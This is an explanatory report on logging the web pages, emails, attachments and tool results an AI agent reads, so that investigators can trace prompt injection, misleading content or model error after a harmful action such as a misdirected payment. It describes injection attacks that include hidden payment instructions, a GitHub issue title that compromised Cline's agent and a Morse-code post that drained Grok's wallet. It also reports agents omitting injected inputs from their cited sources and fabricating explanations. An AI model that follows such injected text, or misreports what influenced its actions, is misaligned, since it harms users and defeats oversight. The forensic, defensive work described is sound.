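# Recording the Web Pages, Documents, Emails and Tool Outputs an AI Agent Reads

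## What an agent reads from outside and how it can cause harm

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Firms use agents to answer mail, write code and pay bills. For this work, an agent has to read web pages, documents, emails and database contents that neither the firm running it (its operator) nor the person giving it a task (its user) wrote. This material, called external input, can steer what the agent does. After a harmful action, somebody will want to know what the agent had read beforehand, and a reliable answer depends on what the operator recorded at the time. Keeping such a record raises legal as well as technical questions, because other people wrote the material and much of it is about them.

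### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The operator's software first assembles the context, meaning the text and images that the model receives at one step. At the start, the context holds the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools with a description of each. A tool is a function the model can call, such as opening a web address, searching a mailbox or making a payment. If the model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the tool result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer, which may take two steps or several hundred.

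A page that an agent opens at step 4 is normally still in the context when the agent makes a payment at step 30, unless the software has shortened the context to save space. So the last thing an agent read before a harmful action may not be what prompted it.

A language model processes everything in its context as one sequence, although the software marks which passages came from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train their models to give those marks weight. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) says models are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because developer instructions and third-party data are mixed, with no reliable way to keep them separate. An accounting program treats the amount field of an invoice only as a number, but a language model reading the same invoice may treat a sentence in it as an instruction to follow.

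### Kinds of external input

Most external input arrives as a tool result, but the routes differ in who can write to them.

| External input | What reaches the model | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Visible text, and often comments and metadata that browsers do not display | The site's owner, visitors who post there, anyone who breaks in |
| Search snippet | A title and a few lines from a page the agent may never open | The page's owner, by way of the search engine |
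| Email | Subject, body and quoted earlier messages | Anyone who has the address |
| Attachment | Text or images from a PDF, spreadsheet or other file | The sender, or whoever made the file |
| Other tool result | Database rows, files, replies from other companies' services | Whoever filled in the field or runs the service |
| Tool description | The text explaining what a tool does and how to call it | The tool's supplier |
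| Stored memory | Notes the agent saved in an earlier session | The agent, working from whatever it had read then |
| Screenshot | An image of the screen, adverts and pop-ups included | Anyone whose content appears on the screen |
| Message from another agent | That agent's output | That agent and, indirectly, the authors of everything it read |

An attacker who can place content somewhere in the agent's surroundings needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Attacks through stored memory are hard to investigate because a note saved in March can affect an action in May, when the page it came from is no longer in the context. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory among four ways that separate teams of researchers broke agents within about ten days in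 July.

### Injection, misleading content and model error

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in an external input so that an agent reading it follows them. Anthropic gives an example in the system card (a published safety and capability report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the reader to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Agents that operate a web browser are especially exposed because, as Anthropic notes, they can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who gains influence over an agent can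 exploit all of these abilities.

Misleading content is false or manipulated information, such as a wrong price, a fake review or an account number that belongs to someone else. An agent that relies on it is still trying to do what the user asked, but is acting on bad facts, much as a human clerk might. Because the content contains no instructions to the agent, a filter that looks for instructions in incoming text won't detect it.

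Sometimes the inputs are sound but the model makes an error, such as transposing two digits, confusing one supplier's details with another's, or making up a number.

Prompt injection, misleading content and model error look alike from the outside. A payment to the wrong account leaves the same entry in the bank's books whichever one caused it. Asking the agent is little help either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model may not disclose the manipulation in its final answer and may even fabricate a plausible explanation. The content the agent read helps distinguish the causes. An instruction in it suggests injection, a false statement suggests misleading content, and clean inputs suggest model error. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent can read an injection, ignore it and then make an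 unrelated mistake, so establishing the cause also takes experiments with the recorded material.

### Injections on the live web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. This left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one address in 124,000. Adding results from two services that scan internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 87% were invisible to a human visitor.

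Few of these texts involve theft. The largest group, 8,894 texts, is meant to disrupt or degrade the system reading the page, mostly by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 forbid AI systems to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to expose bots. Only 13 are attempts to extract data. The count is a minimum because the search relied on known phrases, mostly variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions, and would have missed a line that simply gave false bank details. A site can also serve an injection only to AI agents and show the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

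Google reported similar findings in April 2026 from its own scans of Common Crawl. It found pranks, businesses promoting themselves in AI answers, notices meant to keep agents away, and a small number of unsophisticated malicious attempts. The number of malicious attempts grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals with that figure, so the growth may have started from a very small base.

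Some malicious pages attempt payment fraud. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from a company that sells web security, describes a site posing as documentation for a software library. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. Zscaler built a test agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 different models, four of which paid the fee. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the company suspects the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' typical spending limits. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the requested sum, so it is unclear whether any agent outside the sandbox has paid the fee.

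A second site in the same investigation impersonated a cryptocurrency service and combined hidden instructions with false statements about who had published it. Two of the 26 models judged it genuine when they had no real site to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler supplied the real one.

### How often agents comply

Measured attack success rates for recent models range from zero to more than 50%. Much of the variation comes from how hard the attacker tries and which safeguards are switched on.

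One of the milder harms is that an injection makes a model stray from its task. Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 of the injections they had found, giving the pages to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small models followed the injection in 8.0% of runs when the page was in plain text. Commercial models with unpublished weights did so in 0.6% of runs across all formats. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, whose markup can reveal that a passage is hidden. In six runs the model recognised the injection and complied anyway. None of the runs involved a payment tool or any other way to act, so they provide little evidence about stolen money.

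Attacks written for one particular situation can succeed more often. Dziemian and colleagues, from the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and several AI developers, ran a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers call these rates an upper bound for a single turn because participants, unlike most real attackers, could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with unintended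 financial transactions among the harms.

From these competitions Gray Swan also built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. According to Anthropic's system card, the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts is 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for the strongest model from another company, with most others between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic, which makes the winning model, published them. Anthropic also cautions that a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, and its results with an automated attacker support this. The attacker, trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when a safeguard inspected tool results for injections. In every successful attack, a separate safety filter had diverted the request to an older model, so a record of a run needs to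 name the model that answered. In a browser test with 110 environments, the success rate was 2.64% without safeguards and zero with all of them on.

Cheaper models tend to be more vulnerable to injections. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs, and 41.9% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but its success rate on the user's own task still fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, so an injection can do damage even when the model does not follow it.

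Developers have not published attack success rates for many models. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one, and Google for none with Gemini 3. Developers also expect prompt injection to remain a problem. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not something one solves and moves on from, and OpenAI has admitted that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even when a success rate is available, it describes many attempts, so a firm cannot use it to determine whether a particular payment resulted from an attack.

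### The wrongly paid invoice

In this invented example, a firm has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads an email asking for payment, opens the attached PDF invoice and visits the supplier's web page to check the details. It then pays EUR 18,400 to an account that does not belong to the supplier. The page contained new bank details in text that was hidden from human visitors. Ten days later the supplier asks where its money is, and the firm tries to find out why the agent paid the wrong account, but the hidden text is no longer on the page.

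The firm still has the email and the invoice in its mailbox, and the bank has a record of the payment. These records don't show whether the agent followed an instruction on the page, relied on a false account number there, or got the number wrong by itself. Telling the first two apart requires the page's exact wording, which nobody at the firm has ever seen. The text is an injection if it orders the agent to use the new account from now on, and misleading content if it only lists bank details. That text may since have disappeared from the page. When Khodayari and colleagues went back in January 2026 to the injections they had found in the HTML of web pages, about 34% were no longer there.

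The firm, as operator, needs the answer first, because the remedy depends on the cause. After an injection, it should block the source, screen incoming content and check every other payment the agent made after visiting that page. If the bank details were false, it should add a second check on any change of account. If the model made an error, it should test more or use another model. The supplier is still waiting for its EUR 18,400 and may learn that its own website carried the fraud, which could affect whether the firm has to pay twice. An insurer will ask whether an outsider defrauded the firm or the firm's own software failed, since a policy may cover one and exclude the other. A regulator will want to know whether the firm's controls were adequate and whether other firms' agents read the same page. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge has to divide the loss among the firm, the supplier,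 the company that sold the agent and a thief who may never be found. Each party in court will have reason to prefer a different account of what the agent read.

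## What the record must let an investigator prove

To show that a web page made the agent pay the wrong account, an investigator needs six separate findings, each with its own evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026) traces the basic question, whether an AI system caused the event and, if so, what triggered the action, to earlier work by Schneider and Breitinger. Ordinary logs often show only that the system caused the event. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found while monitoring its own agents that application logs may record the final call to another system without showing which prompt, retrieved content or tool result led to it (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*).

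| Finding | Field that supports it | What an investigator can say without the field |
|---|---|---|
| The content reached the model | The model's input at each step, tool results included | The agent's software fetched the content, or could have |
| It arrived before the action | A sequence number on every input and action | Content and action belong to the same run |
| It contains the value or instruction at issue | The content itself | The agent read something from that address |
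| The user's own request does not contain it | The user's request, word for word | An outside source contains it, but the user may have supplied it too |
| It came from an identified source | Channel, address or sender, time of retrieval, and a link to the stored item | The model received this text from somewhere |
| It changed what the agent did | No single field: the complete input, the model version and its settings, for an experiment | The content was present and fits the action |

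### The invoice, finding by finding

Suppose the firm had recorded the whole run. A clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived that morning. The agent reads the email at step 2, the PDF at step 3 and the supplier's web page at step 4. At step 5 it calls the payment tool with the thief's account number, and at step 6 it receives the bank's confirmation.

To prove that the model received the hidden text, the investigator needs the tool result in the form in which it entered the context. An entry showing that the software requested the page is not enough, because the software may have stripped the text out, cut the page short or passed on a summary. Knowing what the page contains is not enough either. Zscaler had the full text of the payment scam it studied and knew which test models fell for it, but neither fact shows whether any particular agent in use read the page.

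Harm can also occur before the content reaches the model. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill, a package of instructions and commands, for the coding agent Claude Code. When Datadog's researchers reproduced the attack, commands in the skill sent a login token to an address the attacker chose while the software was still preparing the text for the model. The model later refused to run the skill, but the token had already been stolen. An investigator who had only the skill's text and evidence of the theft could easily conclude that the model had followed the skill's instructions.

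In the invoice case, the record needs sequence numbers because the bank's confirmation repeats the thief's account number. Without them, an investigator could see the confirmation as another possible source of the account number, even though it arrived after the payment.

With the text of all three inputs, the investigator can search for the number. If it occurs only in the web page, the investigator can rule out the email and the PDF as direct sources, then read the surrounding words to tell an injection from misleading content. If the number occurs nowhere, model error is the most likely explanation, but the investigator should first check whether a plain search missed the number because it contained spaces, appeared in an image or was encoded. The investigator can't make any of these checks if the firm kept only the page's address.

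The investigator needs a record of the clerk's request from the channel the clerk used, not from an email that quotes the clerk or pretends to. Here the request mentions an invoice but no account number, so the clerk did not supply the thief's details. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started by itself, and those that cannot be classified from the evidence. The clerk told the agent to pay the invoice but did not tell it to change the account. If the firm had lost the request, the investigator could not rule out that the clerk had pasted in the new account number.

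To identify the source, an investigator needs the record to include the page's address and when the agent retrieved it, because the page has since changed. These details identify the supplier's website, but not the person who altered the page. The firm also needs the address to block the page, as the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises after an injection.

The hardest finding is whether the page changed what the agent did. If the account number the agent paid appears in the page and in no other earlier input, that is strong evidence that the agent took it from the page, because a long number is unlikely to match by chance. A match between an instruction in the page and the agent's action is weaker evidence. If the page also urged immediate payment, the agent might have paid at once anyway because the clerk had asked it to. Investigators can test this by running the agent again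 without the page, but *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* warns that model decisions vary from run to run, so even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation.

### An audit of 64 saved actions

Agents often say what they relied on, and an investigator may be tempted to identify the source from that account. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far saved records support such an identification.

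The records came from earlier prompt injection experiments in AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank with 11 tools. The agents were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain the action and list the labels of the inputs it was based on, such as "in-3". The researchers selected 96 runs, half with an attack and half without, regardless of whether the attack had succeeded. In 64 of these, they could use a fixed rule to pick a suitable action and one value in it to trace, such as the recipient's account number.

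Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the evidence as an investigator's assistant might. They had to answer three questions about each case:

- Does the value occur in the user's authentic request?
- Which earlier external records contain it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answer to the citation question depends on a binding, a recorded link between an identifier used in the run and the exact stored item it denotes. Let H be the set of earlier records that contain the value, B the labels the agent listed, and m the table that turns each label into the address of a record. The records that both contain the value and appear in the agent's list are then

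J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B}.

Without m, a reader can work out J only if H is empty or the agent listed nothing. The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases.

In one of these, the agent opened a bill containing a recipient's account number, then sent money to that account and listed "in-3" as its basis. The log showed that the account number appeared in the bill, but nothing in the evidence linked "in-3" to the bill. Sonnet named the bill anyway. When the researchers added a table row linking the two, Sonnet gave the same answer, which the evidence now supported.

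Across the 28 cases, the results with the original labels were:

| Reader and evidence | Justified refusals to decide | Supported findings | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Even without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. Adding the table raised the number of its citation answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49 of the 64, but it raised the number that the supplied evidence justified from 26 to 49.

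Someone with only the evidence behind a guess cannot tell whether it is correct, so even a correct guess is not a finding. Sonnet's 22 correct claims and four incorrect ones rested on the same kind of inference, and the researchers could tell them apart only because they had the complete record. An investigator who has lost the table cannot make that check, and the other side in a dispute can fairly ask how the investigator knows the label means the bill. Asking another model does not help much, because it can make the same guess. In 11 cases both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

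Yun and colleagues also replaced the labels with random ones, in case names such as "in-3" led to guesses. Luna's unsupported claims in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. A stronger model might leave more cases undecided, but it could not recover a link missing from the evidence.

A simple program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer to the citation question in all 64 cases, with or without the table. With the table, it named at least one record in only 24 cases. In 22 others it found that no record met both conditions, and in the remaining 18 it reported that the agent's list was missing. Without the table, it left undecided the 28 cases that needed one. Both model readers got 15 of the 64 cases wrong even with the table, so a firm that has the bindings would do better to use such a program for this step and check any model's answer against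 it.

Even a fully supported citation shows only what the agent listed, which may differ from what influenced it, because the model generates the list like any other text. During development of the attacks, four runs of GPT-5.4 mini ended in an unauthorised action after the agent had received injected text. In all four, the agent's list for the first unauthorised action omitted the input that contained the injection. The agent's longer explanations were no more useful for locating values. When the researchers added the agent's account to the tool log, Luna's correct answers fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, differences too small to establish that the account reduced accuracy.

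The study covers one simulated setting and 13 tasks, and each reader answered only once under each condition. The researchers removed the bindings on purpose, so the results don't show how often real systems lack them. No human investigators took part, and people might guess more or less readily than the models did, but either kind of reader would need the table.

### Incidents with and without the input

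A real attack on Cline, a maker of an AI coding tool, shows the same difference between a plausible guess and a finding. In December 2025 Cline began using an agent built on Claude to sort the issues, or problem reports, that anyone could post on its GitHub page. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, privately reported a weakness in this arrangement and made it public on 9 February 2026. By then he had seen signs that someone had tampered with Cline's build system. He wrote in *Clinejection* (2026) that it was unclear whether the attacker had got in through the issue-sorting agent, though this was "the most obvious path". Eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains what an attacker could do with an issue title but does not identify one used in the attack.

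*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) traced the attack to GitHub issue 8904. Someone using the account name "glthub-actions" opened the issue at 03:51 on 28 January, with a title telling the agent to install a package before continuing. About five minutes later, the attacker closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The issue later disappeared from GitHub, but GH Archive, an independent public archive of GitHub activity, had kept the original title, the time and the account name.

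The archive therefore recorded the content, its source and its place in the sequence of events, but not what the model received or did. The evidence that the content reached Claude is the design of Cline's system, which inserted each new issue's title into Claude's prompt. Khan had also found that Claude ran a similar injected command in every test on a copy of the system. This makes the explanation very likely but doesn't show what happened in that particular run. Cline was lucky that an outsider archives GitHub, whereas nobody keeps a comparable public archive of a firm's incoming email.

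In May 2026, a wallet assigned to Grok, the AI model on the social network X, lost 3 billion DRB tokens worth about $155,000 to $200,000. The transfer is on a public blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* gives the reported explanation: a user posted a payment order in Morse code, Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply, and a payment bot called Bankrbot carried it out. The original post was gone and no copy was available, so CryptoSlate could not review it or establish whether it contained other tricks besides Morse code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its account.

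Even without the post, Bankr's developer could identify the failed control and repair it. The developer said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored replies from Grok and that a rewrite had dropped this protection. Outsiders, however, could not check the exact wording that exploited the gap.

Records can also show that a suspicious input did not cause an error. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash, who owns an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde, describes first suspecting a prompt injection when the agent sent about $450,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The owner traced the larger amount to a crash that had wiped the agent's working context, including the fact that its wallet already held 52 million tokens. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked the balance afterwards and treated the whole balance as the new purchase. The stranger's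 message prompted a payment, but the amount came from the wallet balance, which was accurate. This is the owner's reconstruction, but the stranger's request at least shows that the agent did not simply send the sum it was asked for.

If an input is missing from the record, investigators may be unable to tell what type of failure occurred, even when everyone agrees that there was an injection. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private information, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They list the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning traces as the evidence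 needed to investigate further. Reasoning traces need the same caution as an agent's source list because, as they note, a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its output.

### The minimum fields

The first five findings require six fields. In the invoice case they would hold the following:

| Field | Entry in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Content | The text of the email, PDF and web page as the model received it, hidden passages included |
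| Order | Email 2, PDF 3, web page 4, payment 5, confirmation 6 |
| Channel | User request, mailbox, attachment, web tool or payment tool |
| Source | The sender and message ID, the attachment's file name, the page's address and the time of retrieval |
| Authentic user request | The clerk's exact words, from the clerk's own session |
| Bindings | "in-4" means the web page received at step 4, and this stored item is that page |

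The order field must cover actions as well as inputs, so the log must also include each tool call and the values the agent submitted. An agent's explanations are worth keeping if the record labels them as generated text. Ezell and colleagues go further and would have operators store complete inputs and outputs by default, including those of filters and other software around the model. To test whether the page changed the agent's behaviour, an investigator would also need the model version, settings and system configuration. *AgentTracer* (2026), a method for tracing injections to their source, requires reasoning records as well as the user's request, tool calls and tool results.

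Bindings are easy to lose because the operator's software may create labels that apply to only one run. If an exporter copies the log and the documents but leaves out the table linking them, a later reader can't match them. The agent can also break the connection by writing "supplier's account has changed" in its notes and paying from the notes twenty steps later. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) considers cases like this, where an injected instruction passes through several reasoning steps before a harmful tool call, and concludes that the record must tie the origin of content to each later event. For the invoice, this means recording that the agent wrote the note at a step when the web page was in its context. This link gives the investigator a path to check, but it doesn't prove that the page caused the note.

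Records held by different companies also need to be linked. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate and still not connect the charge to the task. Luitel proposes a random task reference that is sent with each request and appears in every company's records, plus a signed record of what the user authorised. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require a verifiable chain across companies. The firm with the wrongly paid invoice can at least store the bank's transaction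 number beside the tool call that made the payment, so nobody has to match them by amount and date.

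## Choosing where to capture the content

A web page can change several times between the supplier's server and the model, so a firm that stores the page has to choose which version to keep. The practical options are the raw network response, the rendered page, the text that a tool extracts, and the text that the agent's software places in the context.

### From the supplier's server to the model

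Suppose the thief added the new bank details to the page's HTML, the code a server sends for a page, with a style rule that stops browsers from displaying them. When the agent requests the page at step 4, the raw response contains both the bank details and the rule that hides them. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a recorder has to copy the response after decryption. It must also copy the response to the agent's own request, because a site can show an injection only to AI agents and may send a different version to a recorder that visits the page separately.

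A browser renders the code as a page by applying the style rules and running scripts, which can load more text or rewrite what is there. A screenshot of the supplier's page would not show the thief's text, but the browser's internal copy would still contain it, along with anything the scripts had added.

Some tools never render the page. In *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic says its tool does not support pages that scripts build in the browser. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the GitHub user rhyannonjoy tried one such page and got back only a title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu. If a script had supplied the thief's bank details, an agent using this tool might not have received them, but an investigator who opened the page in a browser could find them.

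Most tools then extract the text and discard the code. A simple extractor removes the style rule but keeps the hidden text, so the thief's bank details look like any other line on the page. A stricter extractor drops whatever a visitor can't see, so the attack fails at that step.

Tools may also shorten the page. Anthropic's tool cuts it off at a limit that the operator can set in tokens, the word fragments that models process. An average page of 10 kilobytes takes about 2,500 tokens. In rhyannonjoy's test of a longer page with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the text stopped in the middle of a link, before the page's tutorial began. These tests were small and relied on Claude's description of what it received. Anthropic also lets Claude write code that filters a fetched page before any of it enters the context.

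Some agents have a second, cheaper model summarise a page before the main model reads it. A summary such as "The supplier has a new account number" could come from a page that orders the agent to use the new account or from one that only lists bank details, so the summary can hide whether the page contained an injection or misleading content. The firm needs to record the summarising model's input as well as its output.

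When the context grows too long during a run, the software may replace earlier steps with a summary, a process called compaction. Microsoft's *List conversation items* includes compaction as a type of entry in a stored conversation, alongside messages and web searches. After compaction, the agent may be working from a sentence about the supplier's page instead of the page itself. A recorder therefore has to capture the context at each step, or at least before and after each compaction. Capturing every step can take extra storage because successive requests repeat much of the same text.

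| Capture point | What has changed by then | The thief's hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw network response | Nothing, though scripts may load more text in separate responses | Present, with the rule that hid it |
| Screenshot of the rendered page | Hidden and off-screen text is missing, and scripts may have added text | Absent |
| Extracted text | The code is gone, and the tool may have cut or filtered the page | Present if the extractor ignores visibility, but with no sign that it was hidden |
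| Context | A summary may have replaced the page, and the software may have added labels | Present if it survived the earlier steps, in the wording the model read |

### Which copy answers which question

The firm should capture the context in every run, because it shows what the model read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends logging tool outputs because they feed into later decisions. A raw response can't replace the context, because a length limit might have cut off the bank details before the page reached the model.

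The raw response shows what the source sent, which matters if the firm blames the supplier's website. The supplier can object that its page never contained the number and that the firm's own extraction or summarising software introduced it. The context can't settle that dispute. If the raw response contains the number, the objection fails, and the style rule beside the number suggests that somebody meant to hide it from people. If the number is in the context but not in any response from the supplier's site, the firm has to look for the fault in its own software.

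The firm should keep both copies of any page that can lead to a payment or another action that is hard to reverse. The context alone is enough for most other work. A screenshot is essential when the agent works from screenshots. It can also show what a clerk would have seen when checking the page, which helps in judging whether the clerk was careless.

None of these copies records how much the page influenced the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log reasoning traces that include how retrieved information influenced decisions. These traces warrant the same caution as an agent's list of its sources.

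### Search and browsing run by the model provider

When the model provider runs a search, the operator may never receive a readable copy of the results the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the operator receives each result's address, title, date of the site's last update and encrypted content. If Claude cites the result, the operator also receives up to 150 characters of the cited text. To continue the conversation, the operator must send the encrypted content back unchanged, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it to restore the result to the context. The firm can store the encrypted content, but its investigator can't search it for an account number.

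Other providers' search tools also return pointers to sources. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a record of each action, such as opening a page or searching within it, and a list of the URLs the answer cites. Google's Gemini search tool returns the search queries and links parts of the answer to source URLs.

By default, newer versions of Anthropic's search tool have Claude write code that filters the search results, and only the code's output enters the context. The response that the operator receives still includes the original results unless the operator changes a setting to remove them. An operator that wants a record should leave that setting at its default and save the code's output too. It can also turn filtering off so that the results go directly into the context.

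Anthropic's fetch tool is easier to record because it returns the text of a web page, or the PDF file itself, with the time of retrieval. But it may use a cached copy, so the result does not prove what the supplier's server was sending at that moment. For checking bank details, the firm would do better to run its own fetch tool, so that it can save the raw response and control how much of the page reaches the model.

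### Sub-agents, memory, images and streams

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own context. If a sub-agent visited the supplier's page and reported the thief's account number as confirmed, the main agent's context might contain only that report. The firm needs the sub-agent's context too, and a link from the report to the run that produced it. According to the Singapore Consensus, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents) is responsible for keeping such records coherent across agents and organisations.

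Long-term memory creates a similar gap between runs, because the record of a later run shows the agent's note but not the page it was based on. The recorder should copy each note when the agent writes it, with the run and step number, and again when the agent reads it, because the agent may have edited the note in between. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes memory updates and prompt construction among the events an agent's log should cover.

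A copy of the request may not include the images themselves. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the documentation for an open-source monitoring project's Python library, distinguishes images sent as data from images sent as a file ID or web address. In the last two cases, the recorder has to save the image separately while it is still available. It should save the version sent after any cropping or resizing, because small print that is legible in the original may not be legible to the model.

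A recorder can also lose content when a provider streams its response, sending it in pieces. Anthropic sends the results of its own searches in the same stream as Claude's answer, but in a separate type of block, so a recorder that keeps only the text displayed to the user will miss them. The recorder also needs to mark any stream that breaks off early, so that an investigator doesn't mistake a partial result for a complete one.

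### What existing tools record by default

Standard monitoring tools often record no content unless the operator changes the settings. OpenTelemetry publishes widely used conventions for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes input messages, model outputs, system instructions, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls all opt-in. Without them, a span can still hold the model's name, its settings and the number of tokens, among other details.

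The OpenTelemetry conventions list several reasons for leaving content out: it is often large and sensitive, storing it costs money, regulations may apply, and a firm may want to give different people access to operational data and user data. An operator that does want content can record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing before release. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span.

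External storage can also preserve content that sampling would discard. Many monitoring systems keep only a fraction of their spans to save money, and a firm that kept one run in ten would probably have no record of the wrongly paid invoice. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow operators to upload the content with their own code, called a hook, and recommend running it whether or not the system keeps the span. The uploaded copy then needs its own run and step numbers, because the system may discard the span that refers to it.

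Opting in still doesn't guarantee an exact copy. The conventions allow software to filter or shorten messages, and the hook can change the content before the software records it on a span. For documents an agent retrieves from a database, the conventions recommend recording at least an ID and a relevance score, which don't preserve the text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* describes another opt-in record that can store inputs and outputs independently of spans. It requires messages to be in the order the software sent them to the model, which gives an investigator part of the sequence.

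These details come from the April 2026 text, when OpenTelemetry had not yet written its guidance on streaming or agreed on a common way to record references to external content. In June it moved the conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August they were still under development and had no official release.

Commercial tools have similar defaults. VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, omits prompts, tool arguments and tool results until someone turns on content capture, as OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains. The monitoring software company Grafana Labs has integrations for coding agents that by default send only the model, token usage, tool names and timing.

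Microsoft Purview, a compliance product, keeps a more detailed record of what Microsoft 365 Copilot opened, but still doesn't include the content. According to Microsoft, the audit record lists the ID, name, type and address of each file, email or other resource, along with any sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed the item, and whether the attempt succeeded. A field called XPIADetected shows whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in the item. The prompts and answers appear only as message IDs.

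If the firm's agent had produced this kind of record, the investigator could find the invoice and perhaps see a warning, but would need another copy of the invoice to read the wording that triggered it. Even if the injection field were negative, the invoice could still contain misleading content or an injection that the detector missed.

### The missing Copilot entries

In 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring software, discovered that Copilot's list of opened files could be incomplete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he was trying to create audit entries to test a Pistachio product on 4 July when he noticed that some were missing.

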